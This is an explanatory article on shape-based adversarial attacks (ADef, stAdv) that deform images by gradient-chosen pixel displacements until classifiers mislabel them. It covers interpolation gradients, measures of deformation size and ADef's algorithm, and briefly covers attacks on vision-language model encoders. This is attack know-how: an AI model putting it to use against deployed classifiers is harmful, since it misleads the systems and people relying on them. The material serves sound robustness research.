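# Shape-based adversarial attacks that deform images by gradient steps

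## Adversarial images and the attacks called shape-based

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a machine-learning model errs on it, although a person would still judge it correctly. Attackers usually alter images by adding faint noise, which raises some pixel values a little and lowers others. A shape-based attack moves the pixels instead. The attacker uses the classifier's gradient to choose small shifts and stretches, often of less than a pixel, that deform the image until the classifier mislabels it. The two representative methods are ADef and stAdv. *ADef* (Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson, 2018) deforms the image in repeated small steps. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) introduced stAdv, which optimizes one smooth displacement field, a table of how far each pixel moves.

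### From pixels to scores and back

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, the format of the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, has 784 of them. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for networks trained on the ImageNet photo collection, has 150,528. A classifier turns this list into one raw score per class, called a logit, and outputs the class with the highest logit. A further formula can turn the logits into probabilities without changing their order.

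The lecture slides of Stanford CS231n (2025), a university course on computer vision, give a toy example in which a linear classifier labels a four-pixel image as a cat, dog or ship. The pixel values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. For each class, the classifier multiplies every pixel by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant. The dog score is 1.5 × 56 + 1.3 × 231 + 2.1 × 24 + 0 × 2 + 3.2 = 437.9. The cat score is −96.8 and the ship score is 60.75 (the slide prints 61.95, which leaves out the constant), so the classifier labels the image a dog.

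The gradient of a score with respect to the input gives, for each pixel, how fast the score changes as that pixel's value rises. For a linear classifier, it is the row of weights. Dog leads ship by 377.15 points here, and the gradient of that lead is the difference between the two rows: 1.5, 1.05, 1.9 and 0.3. With only four pixels to change, an attacker who lowers each by one grey level takes just 4.75 points off the lead.

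A deep network stacks many such layers with non-linear functions between them, so its gradient differs from image to image and approximates the network's behaviour well only near the image where it is computed. Backpropagation, the chain-rule procedure that training uses to adjust weights, can also compute the gradient with respect to the pixels while the weights stay fixed. An attacker follows this gradient towards a decision boundary, the set of images at which the two highest scores are equal, and the label changes once the image crosses it.

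Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For an image x and a wrong label, they searched for the smallest change r that makes the network assign that label to x + r, and they found a hard-to-see change for every sample on every network they studied. The direction of the change matters more than its size. The network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly after Gaussian noise had made them hardly readable, but it classified none correctly after much fainter adversarial changes.

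Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why tiny changes to an image can make a network misclassify it. If a linear score is computed from n pixels with weights of average magnitude m, changing each pixel by ε in the harmful direction shifts the score by εmn. This shift grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. Their fast gradient sign method applies the same idea to deep networks in one step, adding to each pixel ε times the sign of the training loss's gradient with respect to that pixel. With ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, one of their MNIST networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits.

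### What the attacker aims at and knows

A targeted attack, which must produce a wrong label chosen beforehand, is harder than an untargeted attack, which can produce any wrong label. The difference persists in vision-language models, which join an image encoder to a language model. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) computed pixel noise on the encoders of four open models, with generous limits of 5% to 20% of the pixel range. The noise changed what the models described in at least 93% of cases, but made them describe a randomly chosen other picture in only about 2% to 47%. Such models are weak at geometry even without an attacker. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.2, since superseded, recognised 99% of rotated photographs as rotations of the original but only 70% of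 rotated handwritten characters.

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and gradients. A black-box attacker has neither, but can often send queries and see either the scores or just the final label, according to the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST (2025). Recent query methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The taxonomy also has a grey-box category for partial knowledge, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its weights.

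Another black-box method is transfer. The attacker makes the image using a surrogate model whose gradients are available, then tries it on the real target. Szegedy and colleagues already found that this works, but unevenly. Digits altered to fool one small network raised the error of a slightly smaller one from 0% to 20.3%, while digits altered to fool the smaller network gave an error of 6.6% on the larger one. Gaussian noise of greater magnitude caused no errors on either network.

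ADef and stAdv are white-box methods, which means they use the gradients of the model they attack. Xiao and colleagues defended that choice with Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Criminals may not need gradients. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked uncertain. Attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images. White-box success rates show how a model performs in the worst case, but they are poor evidence of what real attackers do.

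Success rates from different papers are not always directly comparable, because the papers define them differently. Alaifari and colleagues count only images that the model labelled correctly before the attack. *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines the rate as the percentage of misclassified images. Inception-v3, one of the networks that ADef attacks, labels 77.56% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, so by the second definition an attack that changed nothing would score about 22%.

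### Why pixel-value norms misjudge geometry

Noise attacks usually measure the change in pixel values with an ℓp norm. For a change r with entries r₁, r₂ and so on, the norm is (|r₁|ᵖ + |r₂|ᵖ + …)^(1/p). With p = 2 this is ordinary Euclidean length, and the limiting case ℓ∞ is the largest change at any pixel. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still characterises adversarial examples by a very small norm of the difference between the original and adversarial inputs.

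The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms are poor measures of how visible a movement is. If a row of eight pixels, four black (0) followed by four white (1), shifts one pixel to the right, the fifth pixel turns from white to black. The ℓ∞ norm of the change is then as large as it can be, though the picture looks the same. In a 28 by 28 image with one vertical edge, the same shift changes 28 pixels by 1, so the ℓ2 norm is √28, about 5.3. Changing every pixel by 0.1 instead adds visible grain but measures only 0.1 in ℓ∞ and 2.8 in ℓ2, so both norms rate the grain as the smaller change. If the image consists of black and white stripes one pixel wide, a one-pixel shift across the stripes flips every pixel, and the shifted picture is as far from the original as any image can be.

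Alaifari and colleagues rotated a handwritten digit by 10 degrees and found that its ℓ∞ distance from the original was large, beyond the 0.1 to 0.3 limit that noise attacks on digits usually stay within. A defence that guarantees correct labels only within that limit therefore guarantees nothing about the rotated digit. Photographs have the same problem, although their softer edges make the distances smaller.

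In *Manitest*, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) pointed to a related fault in the ℓ2 distance. They compared an object with two moved copies, neither of which overlapped it. One copy was shifted slightly and the other was shifted far and rotated, yet both were at the same ℓ2 distance from the original. Once a copy no longer overlaps the object, moving it further does not change the distance. Chen and colleagues remark that people can still notice some norm-bounded noise, so a small norm does not guarantee that a change stays hidden.

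### Unrestricted attacks and their three kinds

An attack is unrestricted if it has no small norm bound on pixel changes and the resulting image need only look natural and keep its meaning. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) used the term more broadly. It proposed a contest in which a model had to tell birds from bicycles or abstain, and attackers could submit any image, whether or not it started from an existing photograph. An attacker won if the model confidently labelled an image as one of the two when all the human judges agreed that it unambiguously showed the other.

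Chen and colleagues state the goal as maximising the model's loss on the altered image subject to the condition that the image "is natural", but their formula does not define "natural". Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) criticised this looseness in *SCOOTER* and turned the idea into conditions that an experimenter can test. The original must have one correct label, which the model must have predicted. People must give the altered image the same label, and the model must give it a different one. Finally, people rate how modified the images look, and the average rating for altered images must be within a chosen tolerance of the average for unaltered ones (0.2 in their own study). The unaltered images come from the same collection as the originals, so an altered ImageNet picture can pass even if it has the poor lighting and low resolution of ordinary ImageNet pictures.

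"Unrestricted" overstates the freedom of a shape-based attacker, who limits how far pixels move or how unevenly neighbouring pixels move. Shape-based attacks still fit the definition by Fazlija and colleagues, because it rules out only norm limits on pixel values, and these limits are on displacement. Fazlija and colleagues explicitly include attacks that obey a norm limit elsewhere, such as in the internal representation of an image generator.

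Chen and colleagues group unrestricted attacks by whether they change shape, texture or colour. Texture attacks alter surface patterns or style. Colour attacks repaint regions, often ones that would look plausible in many colours, such as a background wall. Xiao and colleagues make a coarser distinction between lighting and material, which determine how bright a point is, and geometry, which determines where it appears. Under this distinction, texture and colour attacks belong in the same group as ordinary noise, and shape-based attacks form a separate group.

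Chen and colleagues, citing stAdv and ADef, write that shape-based attacks "iteratively apply small deformations to the image through a gradient descent step". This closely follows ADef's abstract, which has "iteratively applying small deformations to the image, found through a gradient descent step". The description fits ADef well, because each round deforms the image that the previous round produced. It fits stAdv less well, because stAdv repeatedly revises a single displacement field and applies each version to the original image, so deformations do not accumulate. stAdv's optimizer, L-BFGS, also goes beyond plain gradient descent by estimating curvature from successive gradients. The two methods therefore share less than the description suggests, though both use the gradient to determine how the displacements change.

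### Two forerunners from 2015

Fawzi and Frossard designed Manitest to measure classifiers rather than attack them. It looks for the smallest shift, rotation or change of scale that alters a classifier's answer. Because the direct ℓ2 distance misjudges movement, they defined distance as the length of the shortest continuous path from the original image to the transformed one, adding up the small image differences along the way. The search spreads outwards over a grid of transformations, in steps of half a pixel for shifts and 9 degrees for rotations, and stops at the first transformation that changes the label.

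Accuracy was a poor guide to this kind of robustness. On MNIST, a convolutional network and another classifier had nearly the same test error, 0.7% and 0.8%, but the network scored 1.7 for robustness to shifts and the other classifier scored 2.1. On CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, a three-layer network was less robust than on digits. For images of average robustness or less, the transformed version that changed the label was hardly distinguishable from the original. *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (2017) later applied the same kind of measure and compared the worst-case transformation with random ones.

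Manitest needs only a classifier's labels, so it works on any classifier. But its computation grows exponentially with the number of parameters, and Fawzi and Frossard intended it for transformations with at most about six. A free deformation has two parameters for every pixel, or 1,568 for an MNIST digit. That is too many for a grid search, so the 2018 attacks used gradients instead.

A gradient is useful for deforming an image only if pixel values change smoothly under tiny movements. If each new pixel copied the nearest old one, a shift of a tenth of a pixel would usually change nothing and the gradient would be zero. *Spatial Transformer Networks* (Jaderberg et al., 2015) avoids this with bilinear interpolation, which sets the value at a point between pixels to a weighted average of its four neighbours. Between a black pixel and a white one, moving the sampling point by a tenth of a pixel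 changes the value by a tenth of the range. Backpropagation can then compute gradients for the sampling coordinates as well as the pixel values.

"Spatial Transformer Networks" used differentiable interpolation to improve recognition. A small network inside the classifier learned to straighten, crop and rescale its input, which reduced the error on rotated digits from 1.2% to 0.7%. Xiao and colleagues used the gradients of the same interpolation to find pixel displacements that make a classifier fail.

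## Describing a deformation by a displacement field

A displacement field τ assigns a vector of two numbers, τ(u), to every pixel position u. The deformed image y takes its value at u from the original image x at the point u + τ(u):

y(u) = x(u + τ(u))

If every vector is zero, the image does not change. If the vectors are all equal and nonzero, the whole image shifts. Rotations, stretches and irregular distortions require vectors that vary across the image. ADef and stAdv both use this definition, although Xiao and colleagues call the field a flow.

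### Why each output pixel reads from the original

The vectors point from the new image back to the old one, so the content moves in the opposite direction. If τ is one pixel to the right everywhere, each pixel takes the value of its right-hand neighbour and the picture moves left. Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, write x(s − τ(s)) instead, which reverses the sign of τ but allows the same deformations.

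Reading backwards gives every output pixel exactly one value. Forward warping, or splatting, instead pushes each original pixel to a new position. As *Animating Pictures with Eulerian Motion Fields* (2020) explains, some output positions then receive no pixel and remain as holes, while others receive several. If a row stretches to twice its length, every second position is empty. If it shrinks to half, two pixels land on each position. *Physically Motivated Knowledge Distillation for Blind Geometric Correction of Side-Scan Sonar Imagery* (2026) uses forward warping and needs a separate step to fill the holes. According to *Softmax Splatting for Video Frame Interpolation* (2020), deep-learning software does not support forward warping because there is no definitive rule for resolving collisions.

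With backward reading, colours stay the same wherever the displacement is zero. For that reason, *Lagrangian Motion Magnification with Double Sparse Optical Flow Decomposition* (2022) found it far inferior for exaggerating facial movements. Suppose that pixel 5 of a white row is black. Setting only τ(6) = −1 turns pixel 6 black, but pixel 5 keeps its own colour, so the dot doubles instead of moving. Setting only τ(5) = 1 gives pixel 5 the colour of its white neighbour, and the dot disappears. A deformation in this sense can therefore add or erase fine detail with a single short vector.

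The field may also point outside the image. Alaifari and colleagues treat the image as zero outside its borders in their general definition, but their discrete version allows only fields that point to positions inside the image. Strictly speaking, this rules out a uniform shift, because the vectors must shrink to zero near at least one border.

### Values between pixels

The point u + τ(u) usually falls between pixels, so its value comes from bilinear interpolation. For a point p with coordinates p₁ and p₂, the weighted average over the four surrounding pixels q is

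x(p) = Σ x(q) · (1 − |p₁ − q₁|) · (1 − |p₂ − q₂|)

For a displacement along a row, the interpolation uses only two pixels. If a pixel has the value 0.2 and its right-hand neighbour 0.8, a displacement of 0.25 pixels to the right gives 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. Between the two pixels, the value rises linearly with a slope of 0.6 per pixel, which is the difference between their values.

If the row below has the values 0.4 and 0.6, a point a quarter of a pixel to the right and half a pixel down gets the average of 0.35 from the upper row and 0.45 from the lower, or 0.40. *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (Ruoss, Baader and colleagues, 2021) shows that the formula within a square of four neighboring pixels always has the form A + Bv + Cw + Dvw, where v and w are the horizontal and vertical coordinates. With coordinates measured from the upper left pixel, the formula here is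 0.2 + 0.6v + 0.2w − 0.4vw. The horizontal slope, 0.6 − 0.4w, falls from 0.6 on the upper row to 0.2 on the lower one.

Since the weights are never negative and add up to one, each new value lies between the lowest and highest of its four neighbours. A deformed image therefore stays within the valid range of pixel values, as Alaifari and colleagues point out, whereas adding noise can push values outside it. In a colour image, all three channels are read at the same point, so they stay aligned.

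Averaging also blurs the image. If an image consists of black and white stripes one pixel wide, a shift of half a pixel across the stripes turns it uniformly grey. At such small displacements, a classifier may be responding to lost contrast as much as to changed geometry. Petrini and colleagues found a related effect when they measured how much random smooth deformations of CIFAR-10 images changed a network's output, relative to random noise of the same size. The result depended on whether they used bilinear or Gaussian interpolation until the average displacement reached about one pixel.

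Many successful attacks fall below that size. The maximum displacement in ADef's fields averages about 0.6 pixels for ImageNet photographs and 1.1 to 1.2 pixels for MNIST digits. Petrini and colleagues tested random rather than adversarial deformations, but their result suggests that the success of a sub-pixel attack could depend partly on the interpolation method.

### The gradient with respect to displacement

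Let f be the score that the attacker wants to raise, such as the lead of a wrong class over the correct one. The vector τ(u) affects only the output pixel u, so the chain rule gives a single product:

∂f/∂τ(u) = ∂f/∂y(u) · ∇x(u + τ(u))

The factor ∂f/∂y(u) is the score's gradient at pixel u, which noise attacks also use. The factor ∇x is the spatial gradient of the original image. Its two components give the change in brightness as the reading point moves horizontally or vertically. For a colour image, the attacker computes the product of the two factors in each channel and adds the three results.

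Suppose the score rises by 2 per unit of brightness at the earlier pixel with the value 0.2. Brightness increases by 0.6 per pixel to the right, so the score rises by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 per pixel of displacement in that direction. Moving the reading point a quarter of a pixel to the right brightens the pixel by 0.15 and adds about 0.3 to the score.

*Adversarial deformations for DNNs* (Alberti, 2019), a set of slides by one of ADef's designers, gives the same product for the first step, when τ is zero and the spatial gradient is that of the undeformed image.

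A displacement field can be interpolated from vectors at a small set of control points instead of having a free vector at every pixel. *AutoFFS* (Friedrich, Bieder and colleagues, 2026) deforms three-dimensional skull images until classifiers assign them to the opposite sex, to help plan facial feminization surgery. It optimizes a lattice of 32 × 32 × 32 control points and interpolates smoothly between them. This takes 98,304 numbers, whereas a free vector at every point of the scans would take about 25 million. The gradient for a control point is a weighted sum of the gradients for the individual displacement vectors in the surrounding region.

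### Why displacement concentrates on edges

In a flat region, the spatial gradient is zero, so the product is zero however strongly the classifier depends on those pixels. The image does not change either, because moving the reading point within a patch of uniform colour returns the same colour. A small deformation therefore cannot put a pattern on a clear sky, as a noise attack can. No deformation can change a completely blank image as long as every reading point stays within the frame.

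At an edge, brightness changes quickly, so a small displacement has a large effect. The spatial gradient there points across the edge, since moving the reading point along a straight edge doesn't change the brightness. Alaifari and colleagues derive from the formula that ADef's fields concentrate on edges, provided that the score gradient is moderate. Xiao and colleagues saw the same pattern in stAdv's fields, where the vectors were usually longer near edges. In a photograph of a mountain bike among other objects, nearly 90% of the displacement was on the bike. Xiao and colleagues take the concentration near edges as a sign that edges matter to classifiers. This is weak evidence, because the spatial gradient would concentrate the field at edges even if the classifier were equally sensitive to every pixel.

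### The kink at whole-number coordinates

The interpolation formula changes whenever the reading point crosses from one cell into the next. In a row of pixels with the values 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, for example, the interpolated brightness has a slope of −0.3 per pixel between the first two pixels and 0.6 between the last two, so it has no derivative at the middle pixel.

When an attack starts from a zero field, every reading point lies on such a kink. Jaderberg and colleagues use a sub-gradient in place of the missing derivative. Their printed formula gives the wrong slope at exact whole-number coordinates, because only the middle pixel contributes and the result is its brightness. In a flat region of brightness 0.9, the formula would give a slope of 0.9 instead of zero. Code that finds the left-hand neighbour by rounding down avoids this error and uses the right-hand slope, which is 0.6 in the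 earlier example.

Another option is to average the two slopes, which gives 0.15 here. At the centre of a dark line one pixel wide, with the values 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8, the average is zero, although a step in either direction would brighten the pixel.

Even away from the kinks, the slope describes only the current cell. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized Multi-Sampling for Differentiable Image Transformation*, call bilinear sampling extremely local for this reason. They instead fitted a slope to eight random samples around each reading point, which reduced one recognition network's error by a relative 14.6%. Their aim was better recognition, but an attacker's gradient through bilinear interpolation is equally local.

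### Four measures of size

Alaifari and colleagues say it is hard to measure a deformation in a way that matches the visible difference, and they use maximum displacement as a proxy. Researchers use four measures. In the formulas, n is the number of pixels and v is one of the four neighbours of pixel u.

- Maximum displacement (T-norm): the largest ‖τ(u)‖₂ in the field.
- ℓ2 size of the whole field: √((1/n) Σ ‖τ(u)‖₂²), the root-mean-square length of the vectors.
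- Smoothness penalty: Σ ‖τ(u) − τ(v)‖₂, summed over every pixel u and each of its neighbours v.
- Flow constraint: ‖τ(u) − τ(v)‖∞ ≤ γ for all neighbours, so neither component may differ by more than γ.

An ADef attack counts as successful only if the maximum displacement is at most 3 pixels, while stAdv minimizes the smoothness penalty along with its attack loss. Ruoss and colleagues limit both the displacement and γ. They also calculate maximum displacement with different measures of vector length. For example, limiting each component to half a pixel still allows a diagonal vector to be 0.71 pixels long.

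A fixed limit in pixels also allows larger displacements, relative to image width, in lower-resolution images. Three pixels are 11% of the width of a 28-pixel-wide MNIST image but 1% of the width of a 299-pixel-wide photograph.

The measures differ sharply on simple cases. The table gives their values for four deformations of a 28 by 28 image, ignoring the rule about reading within the frame. In the jitter, each pixel takes its value from half a pixel to the left or right at random, and the penalty shown is the expected value. The tear moves the upper half of the image half a pixel one way and the lower half the same distance the other way.

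| Deformation | Maximum displacement | ℓ2 size | Smoothness penalty | Smallest γ that allows it | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by 2 pixels across and 1 down | 2.24 | 2.24 | 0 | 0 | Intact |
| Rotation by 10° about the centre | 3.33 | 1.99 | 527 | 0.17 | Intact but tilted |
| Random half-pixel jitter | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1,512 | 1 | Ragged edges |
| Half-pixel tear | 0.5 | 0.5 | 56 | 1 | Upright strokes broken |

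#### Shifts and jitter

Maximum displacement and ℓ2 size depend on the lengths of the vectors, and both are much smaller for the jitter than for the shift, even though the jitter looks more damaging to a viewer. Ruoss and colleagues show that moving every pixel independently by at most one pixel can make an image look badly pixelated. The ℓ2 size can also be small despite a local fault. If one pixel in a 299 by 299 photograph takes its value from 3 pixels away and all the others stay in place, the ℓ2 size is only 0.01.

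The smoothness penalty and γ depend only on differences between neighbouring vectors, so both are zero for a uniform shift of any length, even one that pushes the object half out of the picture. An attacker who must keep the object in place therefore also needs to limit the displacement.

#### Tears

The smoothness penalty is more than nine times larger for the rotation than for the tear, because it sums differences over the whole image and the tear affects only one line. The penalty is also no lower for a gradual change than for a sudden one. If the displacement changes by one pixel between two places, ten steps of 0.1 add as much to the penalty as a single jump of 1. Under the flow constraint, however, the jump needs γ = 1, while the steps need only γ = 0.1.

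Squaring the differences has a similar effect. The penalty is then 1 for the jump and 0.1 in total for the ten steps. Friedrich and colleagues use a squared penalty like this and add a second one, called bending energy, on the second derivatives of the field. Bending energy is zero for both rotations and shifts, because in both cases the displacement changes at a constant rate across the image. It is also zero for a uniform stretch, however extreme, so it cannot replace the other measures.

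#### Rotations

A rotation moves pixels more the farther they are from the centre. A 10-degree rotation moves the corners of an MNIST image 3.3 pixels and those of a 299-pixel photograph about 37, but γ is 0.17 for both. Ruoss and colleagues attribute the large γ of rotations to a "singularity" at the centre, but by their definition neighbouring displacement vectors differ by the same amount everywhere, including at the centre.

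A limit of γ = 0.1 allows a rotation of up to 5.7 degrees, and γ = 0.001 allows about 0.06 degrees. Differences in displacement can accumulate over distance, but at γ = 0.001 the displacements at the two ends of a 28-pixel row can differ by at most 0.027 pixels, so the field is almost a uniform shift.

#### Folds

None of the four measures directly detects a fold. If pixel 5 takes its value from 0.6 pixels to its right and pixel 6 from 0.6 pixels to its left, the values come from positions 5.6 and 5.4, so that part of the image is mirrored. *On Finite Difference Jacobian Computation in Deformable Image Registration* (2022) describes the usual test in medical image alignment, which checks that the Jacobian determinant of the map from u to u + τ(u) is positive everywhere. The determinant gives the local change in area, with a negative sign where the map reverses orientation.

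*Group Invariant Scattering* (2011) gives a simpler condition: the field has no folds if the size of its gradient stays below 1 everywhere. Any γ below 0.5 ensures this in two dimensions. Petrini and colleagues found that steeper random fields could break a single region of a picture into several pieces.

#### Published sizes without units

Xiao and colleagues report an average ℓ2 size for stAdv's fields of 0.0518 on MNIST, 0.00276 on CIFAR-10 and 0.000211 on ImageNet-like photographs, but they do not state the unit. If the unit is pixels, a typical displacement in the photographs would change even the sharpest edge by far less than one of the 256 grey levels. The unit may instead be that of Jaderberg and colleagues, whose coordinates run from −1 to 1 across the image. The figure for photographs would then be about 0.03 pixels, which is more plausible for a working attack.

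Xiao and colleagues also report a root-mean-square measure of the differences between neighbouring vectors. Dividing it by the ℓ2 size cancels the unit. The ratio is 0.16 on MNIST, 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and 1.35 on the photographs; for independent random vectors, it would be about 2.8. Relative to their length, stAdv's displacements were therefore much less smooth on photographs than on digits.

#### Different fields, same image

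Two different fields can produce the same image. Suppose a digit on a blank background does not move. A field can leave the background vectors at zero or make each of them read from another blank pixel 5 pixels away, so the maximum displacement is 0 in the first case and 5 pixels in the second. Similarly, shifting a repeating pattern by one full period changes nothing away from the borders. Alaifari and colleagues note that the size of a field is therefore not a distance between images. The displacement reported for an attack is only an upper limit on the smallest displacement that could produce the same image, and finding that minimum would require a search through all the fields that produce it.

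## ADef, which deforms the image in repeated small steps

ADef approximates the classifier as linear near the current image and computes the smallest displacement field that would change the label under that approximation. It deforms the image by this field and repeats the process on the result until the classifier actually assigns a different label.

The algorithm first appeared in Gauksson's master's thesis, *Adversarial perturbations and deformations for convolutional neural networks* (2017). Gauksson imitated a black-box attacker by estimating the classifier's derivatives from queries. Testing each pixel separately takes at least one query per pixel, or 784 for an MNIST digit, so Gauksson reduced the number of queries by searching in fewer dimensions. The version that Alaifari and colleagues published in 2018 uses exact gradients instead.

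### The noise attack it descends from

ADef adapts a noise attack that Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, designed to find the smallest ℓ2 change that alters a label. Let f be the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one. It is negative while the correct class leads, and the attacker has to raise it to zero. If f is linear with gradient w, the images with f = 0 form a flat surface, and the shortest route to it runs at right angles to the surface:

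r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

In the four-pixel classifier from the Stanford slides, the dog score is 377.15 higher than the ship score, and the gradient of that difference is (1.5, 1.05, 1.9, 0.3). The formula makes the two scores equal by lowering the four pixels by 80.2, 56.2, 101.6 and 16.0 grey levels. This pushes three of the pixels below zero, which a deformation cannot do.

Since a deep network is not linear, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues take the step, compute the gradient at the new image and step again. With two classes, this is a form of Newton's method for finding a root. With more classes, each step moves toward the boundary that is nearest in the linear model. Taking the shortest step each time does not guarantee the smallest total change, but the changes were small in practice. On GoogLeNet, a network for ImageNet photographs, the average change was 0.19% of the image's ℓ2 length,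 compared with 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method.

### One round of ADef

ADef uses the same step but solves for displacements instead of pixel changes. For a small field τ, the score gap of the deformed image y is approximately

f(y) ≈ f(x) + Σ α(u) · τ(u)

Here α(u) is the derivative of f with respect to the displacement at pixel u, evaluated where the displacement field is zero. As in the previous section, it equals the score's gradient at the pixel times the image's spatial gradient there, summed over the colour channels.

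Setting the right-hand side to zero gives one equation with two unknowns per pixel, or 178,802 unknowns for a photograph of 299 by 299 pixels. Infinitely many fields solve it. Alaifari and colleagues take the least-squares solution, which has the smallest ℓ2 size:

τ(u) = −f(x) · α(u) / A, where A = Σ ‖α(u)‖₂²

Each displacement vector is α(u) times the same multiplier. Suppose the gap is −0.6 and only two pixels have nonzero derivative vectors, (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.4). Then A = 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, and the multiplier is 0.6 / 0.25 = 2.4. The displacements are (0.72, 0) and (0, 0.96). The first closes 0.3 × 0.72 = 0.216 of the gap and the second closes 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.384, for a total of 0.6. An attacker who moved only the second pixel would have to move it by 1.5 pixels to close the gap.

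The real classifier rarely matches the linear model that closely, partly because the slope of the interpolated image changes at every pixel. Every round starts at whole-number coordinates, where the image has kinks, so Alaifari and colleagues approximate the spatial gradient there by differences between pixel values.

Xia and Li (2020), in *Improving Resistance to Adversarial Deformations by Regularizing Gradients*, measured how much repeated steps strengthen a related attack. The attack moves pixels according to the sign of the displacement gradient, within a fixed limit on the deformation. One network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 images fell from 90.1% to 38.5% after one step and to 10.5% after 20 steps under the same limit.

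### Smoothing the field

The basic solution lets neighbouring vectors point in opposite directions, which can leave edges ragged. Alaifari and colleagues therefore use a Gaussian filter S, which replaces each vector with a weighted average of the vectors around it. Simply blurring the finished field would leave the gap partly open or overshoot it. Instead, they restrict the search to fields that the filter can produce, which gives

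τ = −f(x) · S(Sα) / ‖Sα‖₂²

The filter appears twice, and the new denominator makes up for what the blurring removes. Because the filter is symmetric, the sum of α(u) · S(Sα)(u) over all pixels equals ‖Sα‖₂², so the field still closes the gap exactly in the linear model. Two passes of a Gaussian filter blur as much as one pass of a filter 1.41 times as wide.

Smoothing makes the displacements longer where neighbouring pixels would otherwise move in opposite directions. Suppose two neighbours in a row have horizontal derivatives of 0.4 and −0.3, and the gap is again −0.6. Without smoothing, they move 0.96 and 0.72 pixels in opposite directions. If the filter averages the two equally, both have to move 6 pixels in the same direction, because the first then adds 2.4 to the score and the second subtracts 1.8, leaving the 0.6 needed to close the gap.

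### Choosing the class and crossing the boundary

The attacker computes a field for each of several candidate classes, usually those whose scores are closest to that of the correct class, and applies the field with the smallest maximum displacement. The chosen candidate can change from round to round. In a targeted attack, the target is the only candidate. In an example from Alberti, a photograph of a fig needed a maximum displacement of 0.9 pixels to be classified as a "grocery store" in an untargeted attack, but 2.6 pixels to be classified as a "gazelle" in a targeted one.

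The rounds can approach the decision boundary without crossing it. If each one closes 90% of the remaining gap, the gap goes from −0.6 to −0.06 and then −0.006, but never reaches zero. The attacker therefore multiplies the sum of the fields from all rounds by an overshoot factor 1 + η and applies the result once to the original image. In the two-pixel example with the gap of −0.6, η = 0.1 lengthens the displacements to 0.79 and 1.06 pixels, and the wrong class leads by 0.06 in the linear model. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used η = 0.02 for noise, while Alaifari and colleagues used 0.1 for photographs and 0.2 for digits.

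ADef is included in Foolbox, a library of attacks. The library's documentation, *Gradient-based attacks*, lists defaults of at most 100 rounds and ten candidate classes. The function's definition sets the width of the smoothing filter to 1, but the description below it gives the default as 0, which means no smoothing.

### The field is smallest by one measure and judged by another

Each unsmoothed step minimizes the ℓ2 size of the field, but Alaifari and colleagues judge success by the field's maximum displacement. The field with the smallest maximum displacement would have vectors of equal length, |f(x)| / Σ ‖α(u)‖₂, each pointing along its own α(u). In the two-pixel example, that length is 0.6 / (0.3 + 0.4), or about 0.86 pixels, while the longer of ADef's two vectors is 0.96 pixels.

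The difference is larger when a few pixels matter much more than the rest. If one pixel has a derivative vector of length 1 and 99 others have vectors of length 0.1, ADef's longest vector is 5.5 times as long as it needs to be. The maximum displacements reported for ADef may therefore be well above the minimum that would fool the model, and some images whose deformations exceeded the limit might have stayed within it with a different step.

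Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the matching formula for noise, which changes every pixel by the same amount. But the equivalent for displacements would move pixels that hardly affect the score as far as those that affect it most, and neighbouring vectors of full length could point in opposite directions.

ADef also mixes the two measures when it chooses a class. Suppose a second wrong class trails by 0.5 and depends only on the first pixel, with a derivative vector of (0.5, 0). Its field moves that pixel by 1 pixel, so its squared vector lengths add up to 1. For the first class's field, with vectors (0.72, 0) and (0, 0.96), they add up to 1.44, so the second class's field has the smaller ℓ2 size. ADef still chooses the first class, because the longest vector in its field is 0.96 pixels, compared with 1 pixel for the second class.

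### The reported total is a sum, but the deformations compose

In the second round, a pixel reads from an image that the first round has already deformed. Its value comes from the original image at u + τ₂(u) + τ₁(u + τ₂(u)), so the exact total displacement is

τ₂(u) + τ₁(u + τ₂(u))

Alaifari and colleagues approximate this by τ₁(u) + τ₂(u), which takes the first field's vector from a slightly wrong place. The error is small if the first field is smooth and the second field's vectors are short. Along a row where neighbouring vectors of τ₁ differ by 0.1 pixels, a second displacement of 0.2 pixels produces an error of about 0.02 pixels. They say the approximation is good when the number of rounds is moderate. The approximation is safer for photographs, which needed about four rounds, than for digits, which needed about ten with a narrower filter.

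Repeated interpolation also blurs the image, which the displacement field does not capture. For example, if every pixel in the row 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 takes its value from half a pixel to its right, the row becomes 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0. A second round with the same field gives 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0, 0. The summed field is a shift of one whole pixel, and applying it once gives 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, without blur. If the second round uses values from half a pixel to the left instead, the summed field is zero everywhere, but the row becomes 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0.

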